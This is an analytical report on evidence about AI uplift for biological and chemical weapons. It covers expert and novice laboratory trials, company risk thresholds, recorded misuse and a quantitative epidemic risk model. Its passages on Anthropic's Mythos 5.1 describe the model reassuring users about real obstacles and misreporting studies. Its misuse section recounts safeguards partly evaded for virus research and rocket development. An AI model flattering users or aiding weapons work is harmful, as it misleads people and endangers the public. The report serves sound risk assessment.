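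These scores compare a model with a single expert. Experts in a team can pass a question to whoever knows the answer, so ten virologists would presumably do much better than 22%. The questions also have known answers, and someone has already worked out what to ask, which may be much of the work in a real project.

Other researchers have tested whether experts do better with a model than without one. In OpenAI's early trial with GPT-4, biology PhDs with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those with only the internet. Students gained 0.25 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. In a smaller trial that Kevin Esvelt published in 2025, biologists with graduate training worked on a problem in an unfamiliar field. Those with AI did slightly worse, partly because false statements from the models misled them, though the difference could also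 have been chance.

Later results were stronger. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level experts with the model did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task as those with only the internet, though this ratio doesn't show how close either group came to success. In its 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic included the scores themselves. Among 33 PhD-level biologists, the average score was 0.64 of the possible total with the model and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. The ratio, about 1.7, was lower than for Opus 4.5, but the trials aren't comparable enough to show that the newer model helped less. No plan in the Mythos Preview trial was fully viable, with or without the model.

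By 2026 models were giving trained people substantial help with written work. But as of the middle of that year, nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether a model helps experts do better physical laboratory work. This is a serious gap, because trained people already have the manual skills a model can't supply and so might make the best use of its advice.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

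Anthropic releases its strongest models to the public as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos, which is the same model with fewer restrictions. On 1 September 2026 the company concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Its experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, for help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a 0, so their average of 2 matches none of their scores. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model a 4.

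Anthropic also ran an exercise that comes unusually close to testing whether a model can replace a specialist. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The biologists on two teams were specialists in the subject, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but independent graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems.

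That is good evidence that a model can narrow the gap between one kind of biologist and another, at least on paper. It is weaker evidence of how much the model narrowed it, because no team worked without the model. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task otherwise, but people sometimes misjudge what they could have done. With only five teams, the graders could also have missed a real difference. And every team had a trained biologist, so we can't tell from the exercise what a model would do for people with no training.

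Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on a narrower computational task, designing biological sequences and predicting their behaviour. It found that the model matched the top performers among 57 people recruited from the leading edge of the American job market in that field. The model did a specialist's work here, but the task was designed to take a person only two or three hours and had a clear score.

Anthropic gave four weaknesses as its reasons for keeping the model below CB-2:

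- It rarely produced ideas that experts thought were really new, and tended to return to the same design however people asked.
- Its strategic judgement was poor. It went along with users' weak assumptions and reassured them about real obstacles until someone objected.
- It almost never invented references, but sometimes misreported what a real study had found.
- It gave guesses as if they were firm estimates, and made plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space that it had been told about.

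The lack of new ideas matters a lot for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, and much less for a group trying to copy a known one. The other three weaknesses would hinder both kinds of work, and they are the sort of mistakes that colleagues catch. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. One good scientist might be enough for a small group to catch these errors, but without one it probably would not.

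### The November models

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for the next version, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic also kept below CB-2. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce what participants wrote in an exercise of at most 16 hours. The estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days. If 16 hours is two working days, participants worked more than seven times as fast with Mythos 5.2 as they would have without it. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of 16 participants thought that they could not have finished in time without the model.

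But no report in these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited studies that were only superficially relevant and couldn't reliably tell which technical details mattered. Producing an unworkable plan seven times as fast therefore saves time mainly for a team that can see what is wrong with it.

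OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and rated it High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that the company tests separately for the High and Critical levels. The company has also begun to test something like scientific judgement. Turner describes one exploratory test of whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and another of whether it could invent new computational methods.

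OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of its model without safeguards, using simple prompts that a non-specialist might write. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Two experts is a very small sample, but they found much the same weakness that Anthropic's testers had found in Claude.

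A model's poor judgement matters less when a laboratory can check its work. In the scorpion-toxin project that Marshall and Juelich described, Claude's shortlist had a few hundred candidate molecules, and laboratory tests confirmed that 17 of them worked. A team doing legitimate science can accept a low success rate because it can test many designs and keep those that work. Without a laboratory, the team couldn't tell which few worked.

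### What a written plan cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from graders reading documents. A score of 0.64 means that a plan earned 64% of the available points, but a plan that earned 95% could still fail if the missing 5% was essential. Small chances of error also compound. If a plan had 20 steps and each had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only about 36%. At 99% per step, it would be about 82%. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tended to overlook this compounding.

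Grading written plans can also make a model look less useful than it is. People in a laboratory who notice that a step has failed can ask the model for help and try again, which over months gives it many chances to correct its own advice. A graded plan doesn't capture those corrections, or show whether the user would notice the failure, describe it accurately and have the skill to carry out the correction.

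A model's hacking ability is much easier to test than its ability to help build a biological weapon. Testers can set up a practice computer and let the model try to break in, but nobody can ethically build and release a biological weapon to see whether a model's advice works. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that biological capability is therefore harder to observe and measure than cyber capability, and that a dangerous advance might catch governments and companies unprepared. The Belfer Center at Harvard still counts laboratories, trained staff and experimental validation among the barriers to misuse, and written tests provide little information about any of them.

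### Companies that grade their own models

The companies choose the tests, recruit most of the experts and decide what the results mean. They lose money if their conclusions require them to restrict a product. Anthropic can also change the definition of CB-2, as it did in May.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic reached that verdict. Anthropic relied heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources on the sequence-design task, so the model might have done better with a larger computing budget. They were most worried that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had let outsiders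 examine other risks.

OpenAI did get an outside check of GPT-6.2. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that began three weeks before release. The testers found that the model was highly capable, but its changes from earlier models were mixed and it showed no distinct leap in biology. They also noticed that an early version rarely refused certain dangerous requests when OpenAI had switched off a separate layer of protection, which a company testing only its own work might have missed. OpenAI corrected this before release.

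Assessments could also be biased even if everyone is honest. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* argues that showing a model has crossed CB-2 requires evidence about the whole path to a weapon, while a single missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Since nobody can test the whole path, there will always be an uncertain step to cite.

The companies have been more cautious than this argument might suggest. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", as quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. (ASL-3 was its name for the level of protection that CB-1 now calls for.) OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High that August without definitive evidence that it met the definition. Anthropic has also restricted Mythos 5 and 5.1 more heavily in biology than it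 did weaker models, though it maintains that neither reaches CB-2. But no published rule obliged the companies to act at that point.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it. He also doubts that these methods would give warning if someone found a way around the models' present failings. The essay on warning levels proposes that companies commit beforehand to measurable thresholds, such as how much time a model saves or how much correction it needs from people. Anthropic already collects some of these numbers. Its graders estimated that Opus 5.5 replaced 8.4 days of work and Mythos 5.2 replaced 15, and a rule set in advance could have determined whether that increase required stronger safeguards.

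## Whether AI help turns novices into competent laboratory workers

A novice with a good plan still has to carry it out. The best evidence on whether AI helps with that is a trial Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied subjects related to biology, so they were new to laboratory work but often not to science.

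Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five harmless tasks: a warm-up, three core tasks and an extension. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help.

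To succeed at a task, a participant had to hand in a sample that met a measurable standard. The staff who checked it didn't know which group it came from. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group managed this.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
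| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did a little better on four of the five tasks. Its clearest lead was on the first core task, which its members also finished about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% against 63%). One significant result among so many comparisons is weak evidence on its own, but Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get further through the work, though it didn't help more of them finish.

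### What the trial rules out

Four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the other group, a difference too small to show whether AI helped or hurt. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

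Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 85% chance that AI helped at all.

The interval is therefore consistent with AI help having no effect, somewhat reducing success or doubling it, but a tripling is unlikely. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that range, an unaided success rate of 6.6% would rise only to about 15.5%, so most novices would still fail.

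But even if AI has a limited effect on a single task, its effect on a long project could be larger. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, it would make success at all three nearly three times as likely. For the effect to multiply this way, the advantage would have to hold at every stage, and the AI group had no advantage on the second core task.

The trial is much better at ruling out the large effect that many people expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, against 19% of the internet group. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group did so, which makes a true rate above about 13% unlikely for similar people using the same models. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

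The results also surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them beforehand. The median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. There were only 17 of them, but their error resembles that of the former weapons scientists who told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that the work was easy until they went through it stage by stage.

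### What participants found useful

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. That makes sense for physical work, since a video can show a movement or a healthy sample that text can only describe.

Members of the AI group used the models regularly, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images. But between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think AI was helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at the first core task, the only one with enough successes to check.

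How much the models helped depended on the task. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for routine work. The second core task also required a model to analyse data and recommend specific materials, and the models often got this wrong. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often.

Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the chats and laboratory notebooks and found that these errors had done more damage than the original analysis suggested. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for the second core task, but many of them had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded.

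So the success rate in the hands-on part of that task may have been as high as 41%, although only 16% of the whole AI group passed. The higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, many of the others had made a mistake that even expert hands-on skill could not have overcome.

### Smaller and earlier studies

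*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, that gives more reason to think AI helps. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab took on a three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's model o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI finished and one without. After a second attempt, four people with AI had finished and three without. A final test confirmed the intended product for three people in the AI group and two in the other.

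Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in its favour as large as the one on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study underpowered and think its observations of how people used AI matter as much as the scores. An early version of the set-up, which used video and speech, repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The later version seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

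AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The entire interval is above the 1.42 estimated for a typical laboratory task.

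Despite the large multiplier, most answers were still wrong with AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, which suggests that they don't come from exactly the same calculation as the 4.16. The study also had few participants for its eight sets of problems. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the computing problems, usually one each.

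Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices must sometimes have ignored good answers or asked the wrong questions.

RAND's planning exercise, published in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes 12 main teams of three people and three additional teams with different kinds of experience. The participants weren't all novices, since the researchers wanted each main team to include someone who knew biology. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

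Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and again for its practical organisation. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a plan that fails badly on either. Scores of 9 and 1 give 3, where an ordinary average would give 5. They found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence because the teams' own skills and approaches probably mattered far more than their access to a model, and 12 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

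Work by the British government seems at first to contradict the Active Site trial. The UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and the government announced that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory task. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard physical tasks.

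The planning result is close to what Zhang and colleagues found in computer-based tasks. The other finding is compatible with the Active Site trial, in which four novices with AI and five without it completed all the core tasks. Evidence that novices can succeed with AI therefore reveals little about uplift unless they are compared with novices who don't have it.

### Why screen results and laboratory results diverge

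Part of the gap comes from scoring. One mistake can ruin a laboratory procedure, as it can a written plan, and participants in the Active Site trial also had to pass three tasks in a row. The AI group's pass rates on these tasks were 69%, 16% and 18%. If the results had been independent, only 2% would have passed all three. The actual figure was 5.2%, presumably because the same people tended to do well on several tasks. Even so, a modest benefit on one task could fail to show up in the final count.

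Novices in a laboratory also have to work out what to ask, while a test gives them the questions. Hong and colleagues think this difficulty, along with beginners' trouble spotting bad advice, may explain why trained researchers have had more success working with AI.

Some of the difficulty of laboratory work is physical, and written guidance does little to help with it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that AI helped professional researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere. If AI helps less in the laboratory even when people already have the manual skills, inexperience can't fully explain its limited benefit there.

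Participants may also have used AI badly. Luca Righetti, who built the epidemic model and was a senior author of the trial, makes this point in an essay for the research organisation METR (2026). The trial measured a model's ability and its users' ability together, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image that might have helped a model find a fault. A determined attacker might practise for longer, or use tools that others had built around the models. An attacker would also be free to study the tasks between sessions, which the trial barred participants from doing.

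Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be outside it. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. Participants were paid to attend and did not have to work in secret. The trial could therefore overstate how many novices would succeed on their own, even if it understates how much AI helps a committed user.

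### Whether basic skills are much of a barrier

In an October 2026 essay, Jia and her colleagues at SecureBio say they think people exaggerate the difficulty of laboratory work by treating very different skills as one. They sort the skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions, or diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented, can take years. They accept that the need for this expert judgement is a real barrier, but consider the need for basic skills a weak one.

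In 2022, American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences. Each year 7,500 students enter an international biology competition, and teenagers have done successful experiments at home. Instructions are widely available, and many procedures tolerate some mistakes.

The Active Site trial partly supports this. More than three-quarters of the internet group passed the warm-up without a teacher or AI, and 55% passed the first core task. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to pass, because scientists usually learn such work from a mentor. Beginners can evidently learn some practical skills quickly on their own.

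The other two core tasks are a problem for the argument, because fewer than one person in five passed either of them, with or without AI. But the trial's 156 hours are only about four weeks of full-time work, and people who failed might have succeeded with several more months, which SecureBio's timescale would allow. Some of the failures also came from wrong choices made at a computer, so they don't measure manual skill.

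But most of the people SecureBio counts had teachers, classmates and a structured course. The number of biology graduates shows that many people can learn laboratory work with this support, not that they can learn it alone. The trial supports SecureBio's claim that manual technique is a weak barrier, but about 94% of novices did not get from a goal to a finished result without help within eight weeks.

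Among the remaining 6%, five people completed the core tasks with only the internet for help, so inexperience was not an absolute barrier even before AI. They worked in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked.

### From 2025 models to those of late 2026

The models that Hong and colleagues tested were out of date by the time the results were published. METR notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants could switch to the newest models, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, only in the last part of the eight-week trial.

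The errors on the second core task are the best reason to expect a different result now. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes and performed much better on badly written prompts. Suppose a newer model had led all 60 people who requested materials for that task to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have passed instead of 12, raising the success rate from 16% to 32%.

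That would still not have turned most of the group into competent laboratory workers. Only 18% of the AI group passed the third core task, so no more than 18% could have completed all three unless better models had also helped with the third. They might have, but nobody has published the same kind of analysis for that task.

Newer models also still struggle to decide what to do next, a decision that comes up constantly in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in company research and asked them to choose the next step. Even the two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice usually couldn't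 supply such a hint, though an experienced scientist could.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces another test, which consists of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI made it because earlier tests relied on images and charts chosen for scientific papers, which are tidier than the failed experiments and conflicting results of ordinary work. None of these tests, including the simulated laboratory that Turner describes, involves a novice working at a laboratory bench.

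As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a new controlled trial of novices in a physical laboratory since February. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR's essay calls for such trials about twice a year. Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run them is a bigger obstacle than money.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a repeat trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Their earlier forecasts had been far too high, and they may now have overcorrected. A trial of the same size would be unlikely to show whether they have, because researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%.

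## How many people would try, and what the risk models show

Trials can show whether AI helps people do something difficult, but not how many people would try to kill on a large scale if doing so became easier. The evidence on that question comes from recorded misuse of AI, most of it conventional violence and cybercrime, and from risk models that rely on judgement where data are missing.

### What violent groups have done with AI

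By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism (2026) had counted more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths. That doesn't mean AI caused the deaths, since an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed just as many people without it.

For her study of Boko Haram, Antonia Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She found that both main factions had used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and post-mission reviews, far more systematically than analysts had assumed. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, but Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving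 From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024. If the earlier dates are right, much of the study describes the use of models that are weak by today's standards.

The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but these fighters still had to learn the jump by trial and error, even if the AI explained it well.

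Some of the former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Juelich stresses that the group's use of AI remains conventional but treats their account as a warning. The account is some evidence that at least one organised group wants such weapons, though considering one takes far less commitment than spending months trying to make it.

Glazzard (2026) found in May that many predicted AI threats were still hypothetical. That remains true of mass-casualty attacks. No public case shows a small group using AI to gain a chemical or biological capability it would otherwise have lacked. But Glazzard also discusses "hidden affordances", uses of a tool that are hard to notice, so what terrorists have done with AI so far may be a poor guide to what they could do with it.

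### What Anthropic found among its users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The users in its five biological cases were working scientists, several of them at state-linked institutions. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It investigated them partly because they had hidden their locations and sometimes the purpose of their work.

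In one case, Claude's biological classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the research continued and Claude later helped edit some of its results. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that its weaker models had given mostly clerical help.

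In a third case, however, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who signed the June letter on DNA screening, reviewed Anthropic's report before its release and took a darker view of these cases. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot easily judge which interpretation is right. The scientists themselves may not know whether their work is meant for weapons.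 Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

On either reading, these were trained people with institutional support, so the cases provide almost no evidence of how many loners want to start an epidemic. Anthropic also chose these cases as its most notable examples, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models.

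Its report gives more detail on small groups in other fields. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing guided rockets. The cell had one copy of the model write code, another do research and a third review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. This is the clearest recorded case of a model replacing part of a weapons team, though it replaced only work done on a computer.

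Anthropic thinks the gap between small and large operators has already closed in cybercrime, where nearly all the work is done on a computer. It describes individuals attacking many victims at once, in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is the company's judgement, not the result of a controlled comparison, but it fits the trials, in which AI helped much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work.

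### Righetti's model, step by step

Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic by counting past ones, because there haven't been any. Righetti's model for GovAI instead starts with the number of people who might conceivably cause one and asks how many would get through each stage:

expected deaths a year = people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try in a year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

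Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else.

The model counts working-age people who could afford to equip a small laboratory. It estimates that about 150,000 of them have relevant doctorates, 20 million have relevant bachelor's degrees and 200 million have neither. These figures are scaled up to the world from American data on degrees and wealth, and they are among the best supported in the model.

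**The share able to make a virus** is the chance that a person who made a serious effort could make a known virus, given a working laboratory and no police interference. Righetti estimates this at 20% for the PhDs, 1% for the graduates and 0.1% for the rest. The specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own field, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources.

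**Share not stopped.** Some people who could do the laboratory work would still fail at getting supplies, setting up in secret, avoiding the police or releasing the virus. Righetti had no direct data on this, so the estimate draws on other difficult crimes. Two of 32 post-war plots against American presidents injured their target, a success rate of 6%, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded, a rate of 78%. The model assumes that, among people who could do the laboratory work, 65% of PhDs, who have better cover stories, and 26% of everyone else would complete the remaining steps.

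Righetti estimates that 0.3 per million PhDs, 0.03 per million graduates and 0.01 per million others try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. A person counts as trying if they spend at least a month of that year on it.

**Chance of an epidemic.** Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people, and estimates the chance that a released virus would cause one by multiplying three judgements of 40%, 50% and 80%. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%.

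**Deaths.** Natural pandemics suggest an average of about 2.5 million deaths, with a likely range from 100,000 to 10 million.

Righetti then supposes that AI has become good enough to pass two tests. In the first, a trial finds that AI lets an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates complete the whole laboratory process within three months. In the second, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of experts scores 7 out of 9. The share able to make a virus would then rise to 40% for PhDs, 11% for graduates and 1% for others. Righetti also doubles the share of people without a doctorate who try, reasoning that better odds would tempt more of them.

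AI's help with planning doesn't change Righetti's numbers. It should mean fewer people are stopped, but Righetti assumes this roughly cancels out because the people AI brings to this stage would be less capable than those who reached it alone.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
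| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Righetti thinks each range in brackets has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The two ranges for the chance of an epidemic overlap because much of the uncertainty is unrelated to AI. In a scenario where AI or another technology also helps people find more dangerous viruses, the yearly chance rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to about 50,000 because the epidemics would be worse.

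The 1.0% figure applies only if AI passes both tests and nobody adds further safeguards, so it is not an estimate of today's risk. The mid-2025 models in the Active Site trial showed no sign of the ten-point gain, and newer models have not been tested this way.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own estimates. Their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. They put expected deaths at 2,000 without AI help and 8,000 with it. The specialists alone estimated a smaller rise, from 5,000 to 7,000. All eleven had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards Righetti's. Even so, some of them gave ranges that did not overlap.

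### Where the risk comes from

Righetti's published inputs also show which people account for the risk. The last two rows of this table multiply them out:

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus | 20%, or 40% with AI | 1%, or 11% with AI | 0.1%, or 1% with AI |
| Not stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
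| Try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |
| Yearly chance of a capable attempt | 0.59%, or 1.17% with AI | 0.16%, or 3.43% with AI | 0.05%, or 1.04% with AI |
| Share of the total risk | 74%, or 21% with AI | 20%, or 61% with AI | 7%, or 18% with AI |

In the model, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI help, even though graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI help, the risk from PhDs doubles and the risk from graduates rises 22-fold, so graduates then account for about three-fifths of the total. These results fit both the view that skilled people are the main danger today and Amodei's view of what would happen if AI taught novices well enough.

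The totals imply one capable attempt about every 126 years without AI help and about every 18 years with it. Only a fifth of those attempts would cause an epidemic.

These calculations treat the third row as the share of people who succeed. The summary tables in Righetti's report label it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but that label must be wrong, because the main text defines the figure as a success rate. The arithmetic also fits a success rate. Righetti estimates that 33,000 PhDs could do the laboratory work and that 22,000 of them could do the rest as well, which is about 65%. If the label were right, that share would be 35%. Anyone who relied on the label would conclude that PhDs are the people most likely to be stopped, when Righetti thinks they are the least likely.

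The success rate for people without a doctorate is also inconsistent. The text gives reasons for using 50%, but the tables use 26%. At 50%, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.2% without AI help and nearly 2% with it, so the choice matters a good deal in the AI scenario.

### Why the products and the published results differ

Multiplying the figures in the table gives a yearly chance of 0.16% without AI help and 1.13% with it, close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%. The same method does not reproduce the published estimate of deaths. A 0.15% yearly chance of 2.5 million deaths averages 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice the published 2,000.

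This is because Righetti's published results are medians, the middle values of 100,000 computer runs, rather than products of single numbers. Each run drew a value for every input from its likely range and multiplied them. Most of the ranges have a long tail of very high values, which raises the average without moving the median. The figure of 2.5 million deaths is an average raised in this way, whereas the median for a range of 100,000 to 10 million would be nearer one million.

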